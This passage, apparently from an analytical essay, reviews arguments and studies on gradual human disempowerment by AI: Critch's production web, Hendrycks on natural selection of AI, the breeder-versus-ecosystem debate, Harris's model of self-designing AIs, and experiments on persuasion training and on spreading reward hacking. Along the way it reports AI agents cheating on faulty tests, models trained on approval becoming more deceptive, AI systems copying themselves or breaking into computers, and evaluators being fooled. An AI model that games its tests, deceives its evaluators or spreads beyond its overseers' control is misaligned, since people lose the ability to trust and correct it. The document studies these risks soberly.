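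The plan also requires competition to end, which in Shulman's universe happens when there is nothing left to reach. A clothing company that planned to pay its workers well after beating its rivals might wait forever, because new rivals can always enter the market. Some values also can't be put off until competition ends. A commenter on Shulman's post asked whether the ships' control systems might suffer on the way, with every failed ship experiencing something like starvation. Shulman replied that the ships would have little room for computation, so their experiences would count for little compared with the happy lives that came later. That answer works for someone who adds up happiness and suffering across the whole future, but less well for someone who thinks it wrong to make one mind suffer for the benefit of others.

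## Could companies and states push people aside with no one intending it?

A third version of the argument begins with ordinary companies and governments, whose owners and leaders want ordinary things. They hand one task after another to AI because each handover benefits them, until people have little influence over what companies and governments do. This version requires neither Shulman's Locusts, which want growth for its own sake, nor Hanson's economy, which runs on copied minds.

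### An economy with no customers

*Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs businesses better. Each change raises profits. Later, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on building mines and factories, and perhaps reach other planets, without benefiting anyone.

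Alexander doubted his own story. The first companies had to sell to people and the next ones had to sell to those companies, so every chain of customers should end with a person. Every chain of owners should too, since a person had to put up the first money. In theory, two firms could do without human customers by trading only with each other, one turning steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to mine steel. But he couldn't see why anyone would pay to set up such a loop, so it would have to form by accident.

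He thought long chains of companies were one way this could happen. If a hundred companies stood between a mine and the people it finally serves, and each preserved 99 percent of the purpose that reached it, only about 37 percent of the original purpose would remain at the end. The numbers are illustrative, and the losses compound this way only if the people at the end can't complain or take their money elsewhere.

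Alexander also expected automated companies to be hard to regulate. A ride-hailing program that took payment in digital currency could pay for its own computing. A government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the service it would have to arrest the drivers and passengers. He still thought this future unlikely, because he expected a laboratory to produce a superintelligence before a whole economy could form around such companies.

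### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) told a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, in which software companies start selling a program that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the program can direct their staff without them. Firms that keep human managers decide more slowly and fall behind, so most firms adopt the program.

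The most automated firms make deals fastest, and they increasingly make them with one another. Together, firms in mining, construction, utilities and robotics can produce almost anything they need. Critch calls this group the "production web". One member adapts the management software to do engineering, including improving the software itself. Within a few years, robots and software replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous payoffs.

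For a while people do well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with few records to inspect. Lawyers struggle to bring a competition case because they would have to show harm to consumers, who have more than ever before. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

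By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and supply most of what everyone needs. The firms no longer have to please people, so less and less of what they make is for people. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until nobody can survive.

### Why swapping the roles changes little

Critch then retold the story in two versions, with different actors but the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the other, banks automate and keep up with the firms, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms and grow rich, and the others have to follow or fall behind.

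He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it continues when something disturbs one part of it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who plays which part. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but they all end up at the same restaurant.

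In the production web, a firm that refuses to automate loses customers to a faster competitor. Shutting down a single company or correcting a single AI system might therefore achieve little. Critch wants AI systems to care about human survival, but he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure on all the firms at once. He adds that some competition is good, such as competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

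All three stories assume that slower firms soon lose, so the fact that they end the same way doesn't make that ending likely. One reader, who assigned the post to every researcher they mentored, still found this assumption unconvincing. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that automate.

Critch's fastest scenario takes little more than a year. Automated organisations build factories that build more factories, and three of these organisations start to cover the Earth with them. To avoid fighting, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, but people still die out.

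### Where would an obedient company's resources go?

In the comments, Paul Christiano asked how this could happen if each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted. Such a company would automate as fully as its rivals, trade as fast and produce as much, then pay the proceeds to its shareholders or invest them for later, in line with his strategy-stealing assumption. He asked when it would start using its resources against the shareholders' interests. He argued that if oxygen were running out, a loyal AI should work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity, and that a loyal automated chief executive would explain to the board what was happening.

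Critch replied that the board might give up its conversations with the automated chief executive. At first the AI meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. The boards would all prefer to slow down together, but they never manage to agree to it. Critch accepted that this was a bargaining failure and said he should have made that clearer.

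He also treats alignment as a matter of degree. Even a system that is 99.99 percent faithful could drift far from its original values if the errors compound, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

Christiano considers an AI clearly misaligned if it keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board members really want, or if it takes people's property and doesn't give it back when they ask. On this view, Critch's story depends on the failure that alignment researchers are already trying to prevent.

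Christiano and Critch disagree partly about what to call misaligned and partly about how much growth a company gives up by staying faithful to people. Suppose ordinary companies grow by 10 percent a year. If regular meetings with the board reduced one company's growth to 9.9 percent, it would be about 4 percent smaller than its rivals after fifty years. If they reduced it to 5 percent, it would be about a tenth of their size. Christiano expects something like the first case, and Critch fears something closer to the second.

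Christiano estimated that if people on average saved 99 percent of their income and he saved only 95 percent, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is nearer a third.) Keeping people alive and comfortable would take much less than that, so he thought competition would be too weak to remove them unless AI systems proved hard to make loyal.

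Critch was thinking of advantages that are each too small to alarm a government but matter when added together. He imagined two rival countries whose cultures both want to preserve human values. A group within one country comes to care only about efficient business and makes that country more productive. The other country copies this group to keep up. The two business groups want the same simple thing, so they cooperate with each other better than their countries do.

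Christiano asked why companies that all value growth would help one another, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but any two self-interested firms would do that. Christiano's argument is stronger, because firms that each care only about their own growth have no special reason to help one another.

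Shulman argued that a few governments could stop the whole process. The United States, its allies and China already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn the leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch saw at least a 10 percent chance that, within this century, rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until people died out.

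The disagreement affected what each thought new researchers should work on. Critch wanted more of them to study how companies and countries with advanced AI could reach agreements. Christiano thought they would usually achieve more by making individual systems loyal.

### What keeps institutions on people's side

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

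Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose that income, and with it their influence as customers, unless they owned capital or the government gave them a share.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In the worse one, people can no longer afford land and energy, as Korinek and Stiglitz feared.

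Governments depend on people in similar ways. A dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with an automated army, funded by taxes on AI companies, would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted. "Rentier states", which live on income from oil or other resources, are a partial precedent. They don't need to tax their citizens as much, and tend to give them less say. By contrast, the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers to compete, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn both countries into democracies within two generations.

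Ideas have also depended on people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers often died out with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, harmful ideas could keep spreading even if they helped no human community.

The main example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text were later enough to get other companies' models to imitate it. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small. Sydney is also weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs people, since it spread through people's fascination with it.

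### Competition between states

A government might want to keep human officials and soldiers even if machines were cheaper, but it would have to compete with governments that used machines instead. *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes et al., 2024) argues that this kind of pressure has long shaped how well people live. In the paper's words, under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Even an invention that looks helpful can make people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage over more equal ones.

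Suppose two kingdoms rely on large armies of free farmers, so their rulers have to win the farmers' support. Someone invents a weapon that lets a few hundred professionals defeat thousands of farmers. One ruler buys it, stops consulting the farmers and taxes them more heavily to pay for more professionals. The other ruler may prefer the old arrangement, but could lose the next war by keeping it.

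By the same reasoning, competition between states can also help ordinary people. If the invention had instead been a gun that any farmer could use, rulers would have needed the farmers more. South Korea and Taiwan fit this pattern, except that their rulers needed educated workers rather than armed farmers. The argument matters for AI because machines that can replace workers, soldiers and officials would change which kind of state has the advantage.

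### How the pressure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not keep one another in check, because companies can influence the governments that are supposed to regulate them, and governments can influence the voters who are supposed to control them. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation, and the richer they become, the more they can spend on opposing it.

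Using one institution to repair another can also shift the problem. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it later cuts the payments, they can't threaten to stop working. Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal to tax land and share the proceeds has the same weakness, because it works only as long as the government chooses to continue it.

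This partly answers Christiano's question about where a loyal company's resources would go. They could go to its shareholders, as he says, but the many people who own no shares would still be left out. Similarly, a perfectly obedient AI in a police ministry would serve whoever ran the ministry. Ownership may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

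But loyal AI would make some of these outcomes easier to avoid. Ordinary people with capable AI advisers could notice a bad law sooner and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI "delegates" to argue for people's interests. They also propose tracking how many major business decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI income to support human work.

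Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary. Companies have a strong reason to get round a limit that costs them a lot of profit, and countries that refuse to adopt it may become the most powerful. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Critch had also become much more worried. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to their extinction.

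### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that this picture makes people too passive. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. For example, as companies replace workers, the workers may organise and politicians may compete for their votes. It would be historically unusual for a society to slide towards disaster without serious opposition.

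People also react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they rush to withdraw their money and may make it fail even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a similar upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity". AI adoption might then stop, reverse or split along national lines.

This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but answer that AI could weaken the usual means of resistance. Strikes work while employers need workers, and mass protests are more dangerous to a government whose soldiers might join them. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early on, which is when Jedlička expects it. It is less clear that resistance would help, because a government frightened by unrest might automate its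 police sooner.

Critics have also asked what would count as disempowerment. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and never have a realistic way to get it back, so depending on AI isn't enough. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations gives up little control if its managers can overrule or replace the program, but much more if no one remembers how to run the hospital without it.

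*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the danger as serious but says researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. Without one, commanders might lose control through many small changes and find out only afterwards.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) thinks the danger is greatest in culture. People notice when they lose a job or their vote stops mattering, but if AI gradually changes what they want, they may be satisfied with the result and see nothing to resist. This is possible but hard to test, because their satisfaction could mean either that nothing is wrong or that AI has already changed what they want. Sahoo proposes measuring things that don't depend on satisfaction, such as how much of the material that is widely seen people create, and how much of it people rather than algorithms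 select.

### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't truly their own, or acts against their values. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

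A chat transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". In one severe pattern, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In another, users asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the chatbot's answers word for word.

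| What the models detected | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted such beliefs and acted on them | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of a severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% |

These percentages are small, but if people had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would fall in the first row. The risk also varied by subject. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

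Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably too low, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never come back to say so. Mistakes by the rating model could push the figures in either direction. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. A moderate case rated as severe would still fall within that margin, and such errors could noticeably change a rate below one in a thousand.

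The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. Users gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This finding is the most relevant to the larger argument because companies use human ratings to train chatbots and could end up rewarding answers that users later regret. However, a thumbs-up doesn't show that a user will stay with the product, or that a more careful competitor would lose customers.

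None of this measures people's influence over an economy or a government. Someone can keep or lose a job and a vote whether or not they believe a chatbot's flattery. The study also doesn't compare chatbots' advice with the advice people would otherwise have taken from friends, horoscopes or search engines.

Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two kinds of disempowerment could be connected. Before AI replaces workers, people who use it may outcompete people who don't. If those users replace their own judgments with the AI's, a growing share of important work could come to reflect values that nobody chose. To test this, researchers would have to follow people at work and find out whether AI changed the values behind their decisions, and whether the people it changed most were the ones who got ahead.

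## Does selection already act on AI systems?

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems never changed, but companies change them constantly. They build many versions, keep the ones that do best in tests or with customers, and make the next versions from those. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research group, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, and that selection will tend to favour AI systems that spread at people's expense.

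### Three conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks takes his conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to things that aren't alive, such as web browsers. Google's Chrome won users with new features while Microsoft's Internet Explorer became slow and unreliable, and Microsoft eventually moved to a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

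AI systems vary because their users want different things from them. An army and an advertising agency might start from the same model but train it for different work and give it different limits.

Retention is easier for AI than for animals, because a developer can copy a program exactly or train last year's model further. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits data, code and training methods from earlier ones. Hendrycks also counts imitation as retention, as when one AI system picks up another's behaviour.

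AI systems also spread at different rates. People adopt useful ones, but they may also adopt one that only seems useful because it tells them what they want to hear. Being hard to remove also helps a system stay in use. If a company has to drop either the program that writes its newsletter or the one that runs its payroll, stock and deliveries, it will probably drop the newsletter program, even if the other is worse at its job.

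Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" when it increases the spread of one's own information, often at the expense of others. Male lions are selfish in this sense when they kill cubs fathered by rivals, whatever they feel about it. A payroll program has no wish to survive, but its behaviour would be selfish if it kept the program in use at the company's expense. An AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish too, so the definition can include a harmless translation program that puts a translator out of work. The more frightening kinds of selfishness, such as deceiving people or resisting their control, need separate evidence.

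### Why count a company's choice as natural?

People decide which AI systems to build and buy, but Hendrycks still calls this natural selection because, he argues, competition leaves them little real choice. Like Carlsmith's AI with a firm rule against lying and stealing, an AI that never breaks the law may lose to one whose owner tells it only not to get caught. If other companies copy the winner to stay in business, more AI systems will break the law when they can get away with it, even though nobody set out to give AI systems that trait.

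As with the keepers and droppers, a small repeated disadvantage is enough for selection to act. Hendrycks concludes that making AI decent wouldn't help much if only some developers did it, because the others could outcompete them. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process.

He thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules inside Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They understand much less about how a modern language model reaches its answers, but developers accepted this because the newer systems can do much more. This is a fair example of giving up something valuable for performance, but it is weak evidence for selfishness, since a system can be hard to inspect without spreading in ways that harm others.

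### The breeder's reply

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding.

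According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that both kinds fit the definition, but they think the difference matters a great deal for predicting what AI will be like. Wild animals compete to survive and reproduce, which usually favours selfishness. Domesticated animals reproduce when people let them, so the outcome depends on what those people want.

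By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release; GPT-5 did not evolve from slightly different copies of GPT-4 that competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people also breed dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AI.

Boudry and Friederich also dispute the idea that commercial competition must make a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding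 genes, and that this sometimes produced poisonous potatoes but not selfish crops.

This is a strong reply to the claim that selection must produce selfish AI. It is less reassuring about competition, because breeders compete too. Someone who breeds fighting dogs may prefer gentle ones, but gentle ones will lose. A company can control every copy of its AI and still have to choose the version that sells. Aviation had an advantage because the people who bought tickets were also the ones who would die in a crash. If an AI system mostly harms people other than its buyers, the company's situation is more like that of the fish farm owners in Alexander's example, who each gained by polluting a lake they shared.

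*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that AI will become selfish. Living things die unless they keep finding food and repairing themselves, and selection has given them drives that help them do it. A language model has no body to maintain, and its goals come from its users' prompts. This is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot wants to live. But selection can still favor a system that doesn't want to live, as it did when the company kept the payroll program.

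### What breeders can't see

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man, as a breeder, can act only on "external and visible characters". An AI that knew people were looking for signs of selfishness might therefore hide them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would also have to become a little more selfish without the designers noticing and correcting it.

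Their answer works against deliberate scheming, but an AI can mislead people without any hidden goal. If raters can't check a model's answers, they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A company that follows their ratings will then produce a more confident and less accurate model, even though people made every choice.

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems reproduce in the open and selection happens without human control. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, the researchers' main recommendation is that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under centralised and complete human control,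 which goes further than each company controlling its own models.

Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the distinction is much the same as his own, and that the world is further from the ecosystem scenario than the three suggest. Nobody in this exchange thinks it would be safe to let AI systems reproduce freely. Boudry and Friederich had already agreed that AI that "went feral" could be a grave danger.

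In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even careful breeding could go wrong, because people will have to judge complicated AI systems by their behaviour, and tests easily miss rare disasters. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every million tasks. A company that tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, it will fail catastrophically about 100 times a day.

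They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without anyone explicitly asking them to, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this behavior didn't result from evolution. Copying alone wouldn't start evolution, because the copies would also have to keep finding computers to run on, pass on their differences, and survive people's attempts to delete them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until someone defines how to measure when an AI system has come close to the ecosystem case.

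### When AI systems design their successors

A dog breeder chooses which dogs will mate but doesn't design the puppies. People may end up in a similar position if AI systems do most of the work of designing new ones. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this case. Each AI program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power to give them:

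*y*<sub>n</sub>(*t* + 1) = Σ<sub>m</sub> *Q*<sub>nm</sub> × *f*<sub>m</sub> × *y*<sub>m</sub>(*t*)

Here *y*<sub>n</sub>(*t*) is the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, and *Q*<sub>nm</sub> is the probability that program *m* designs program *n* as its successor. The fitness *f*<sub>m</sub> is the share of computing power that people allocate to program *m*'s successors. People control *f*, but *Q* depends on the programs. Harris arranges all possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, so no line of descent returns to an earlier design.

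In biology, Fisher's theorem implies that average fitness never falls if offspring are identical to their parents. Each generation, it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Suppose half of a population leave one offspring each and the other half leave three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average should be 2.5. This is correct because three quarters of that generation belong to the type that leaves three.

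Harris shows that this guarantee disappears when AI systems design their successors. A program might design a slightly worse one, which designs a worse one still, until fitness falls to zero. Long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does. If one program produces four successors that each only replace themselves, a line that doubles every generation will catch up in the second generation and overtake it in the third.

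His main result also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of successors just like itself. The population's fitness then approaches the highest level that any reachable program has. Once a very successful program appears, part of its line stays as successful as it was and eventually outgrows everything else.

This would be good news if people gave computing power only to programs that really helped them, but programs can also gain it by fooling their evaluators. Suppose one program has an ability of 10, and another has an ability of 9 but fools its evaluators into adding 3 to its score. If computing power is allocated in proportion to the scores, the second program grows 20 percent faster per generation, and after ten generations it has gained on the first about sixfold. A program with an ability of 10 that also fooled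 its evaluators would do better still, so selection favours ability and deception together. People can therefore control fitness completely and still breed for deception, because they reward what they believe about a program. Harris suggests basing rewards on objective tasks instead of human judgement. He notes that his programs don't communicate or react to what people do, while real ones can do both.

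Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, give the AI more control. It decides how many variants of itself to try, scores them and keeps the best. Their underlying model resembles birds that can nest in a valley or on a hill. Suppose that valley nests survive only in dry years, hill nests survive only in wet ones, and 70 percent of years are dry. A family of birds that always nests in the valley will die out in the first wet year. The family that grows fastest over time puts 70 percent of its nests in the valley. If *p* is the share of dry years and *f* is the share of valley nests, the growth a family loses by choosing another split is:

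loss = *p* ln(*p* ÷ *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *f*))

An even split gives a loss of 0.082, or about 8 percent less growth a year than the best split. Suppose an AI starts from an even split and looks for improvements using a scoring program based on the wrong figure of 90 percent dry years. As the AI moves from 50 percent towards 90, its score keeps rising, but its real growth improves only up to 70 percent and then gets worse. At 90 percent the loss is 0.154, or about 14 percent less growth a year, so the AI ends up worse off than when it started, and trying more variants only gets it to that point sooner.

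Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct such a mistake, though perhaps slowly, because families that follow the wrong score grow less. Whoever sets the score controls the direction at first, but real outcomes determine it later. This helps only if the behaviour that spreads best is also the behaviour people want. If harmful behaviour spread best, the same process would push a population of well-behaved AI systems towards it.

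### Training a model to win people over

In "Moloch's Bargain", the experiment with simulated audiences, El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

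During training, a model wrote two messages about the same item. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played twenty audience members with different personalities, who each commented and picked a favourite. The researchers then trained the writing model to produce more messages like the one the majority had picked. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They used GPT-4o to look for deception and other harmful content in the test messages.

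Besides the sales and social media figures given earlier, the headline results included a 4.9 percent rise in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation. The gains are differences from an even contest. The simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's pitch 56.3 percent of the time, instead of 50. The harms are relative increases in rates that were mostly low to begin with:

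| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen: untrained | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments | Llama: untrained | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Election disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
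| Social media disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The headline results for sales and elections each combine figures from different models or training methods. The 6.3 percent gain in sales came from the Llama model trained on choices alone, whose deception rose by 5.7 percent, not the headline 14.0 percent. The 4.9 percent gain in votes came from Llama, but the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation came from a version of Qwen whose votes rose by only 2.4 percent.

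The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing is also tiny, at about three more misleading pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times. The trained and untrained models had the same rate in two of those runs, so the whole increase came from the third. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, which came from Qwen's social media posts, is much better supported, because the rate nearly tripled in every run. One trained model, for example, reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article gave the toll as at least 78. But Llama's disinformation fell by 29 percent after the same training.

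The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated people. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches still rose by 18 percent on average and populist language by 19 percent, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval therefore often made these models behave worse, but not in every case or by a predictable amount.

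Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training worked on more than simulated customers. The result doesn't show that buyers would still have been happy after receiving the product.

### Did rivalry cause the deception?

The two messages in each training contest came from the same model. No rival company changed its methods in response, and no company lost money or closed. A monopoly that wanted higher approval ratings could train its model in the same way. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than its name suggests: training a model on an audience's choices can make it less honest.

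Training Qwen on simulated customers' choices raised its rate of misleading sales pitches by 57 percent, but the customers preferred its new pitches only 50.1 percent of the time. If Qwen had become more deceptive because deception wins customers, the new pitches should have won more often. Some of the increase may have come from the training process itself, which researchers could test by training another copy on randomly chosen messages. To test whether rivalry matters, they could compare a model trained to beat a competitor with one trained to raise its own rating when no competitor exists.

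Rivalry could still explain why a company would use such training and refuse to stop. If customers rewarded misleading pitches and the harm fell on other people, the company would have the same reason as Steve, the fish farmer who switched off his filter. But the people who control the training can also refuse to run it. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it blocks training on election content. They found no similar block for sales or social media. OpenAI was acting as a breeder here, but it controlled only its own models, and anyone can train Qwen or Llama at home.

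### Cheating that spreads through a team

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how AI agents affect one another when nobody retrains them. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is scored. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could honestly report the fault or hand in correct code that failed, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

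Vaid ran 17 experiments, writing down the methods and predictions for each in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 16,000 of these were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions. An automatic system marked a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

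A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who saw an empty record but not the sentence.

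Models differed a great deal. A single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or every task, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

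Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass it. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

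These results complicate Harris's advice to reward AI systems based on objective tasks instead of judgement, because an objective measure helps only if it measures the right thing. The automatic test was objective, but it accepted the cheats and rejected every correct program. The reviewer, which used judgement, caught nearly all of the cheats.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

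### Imitation is not selection

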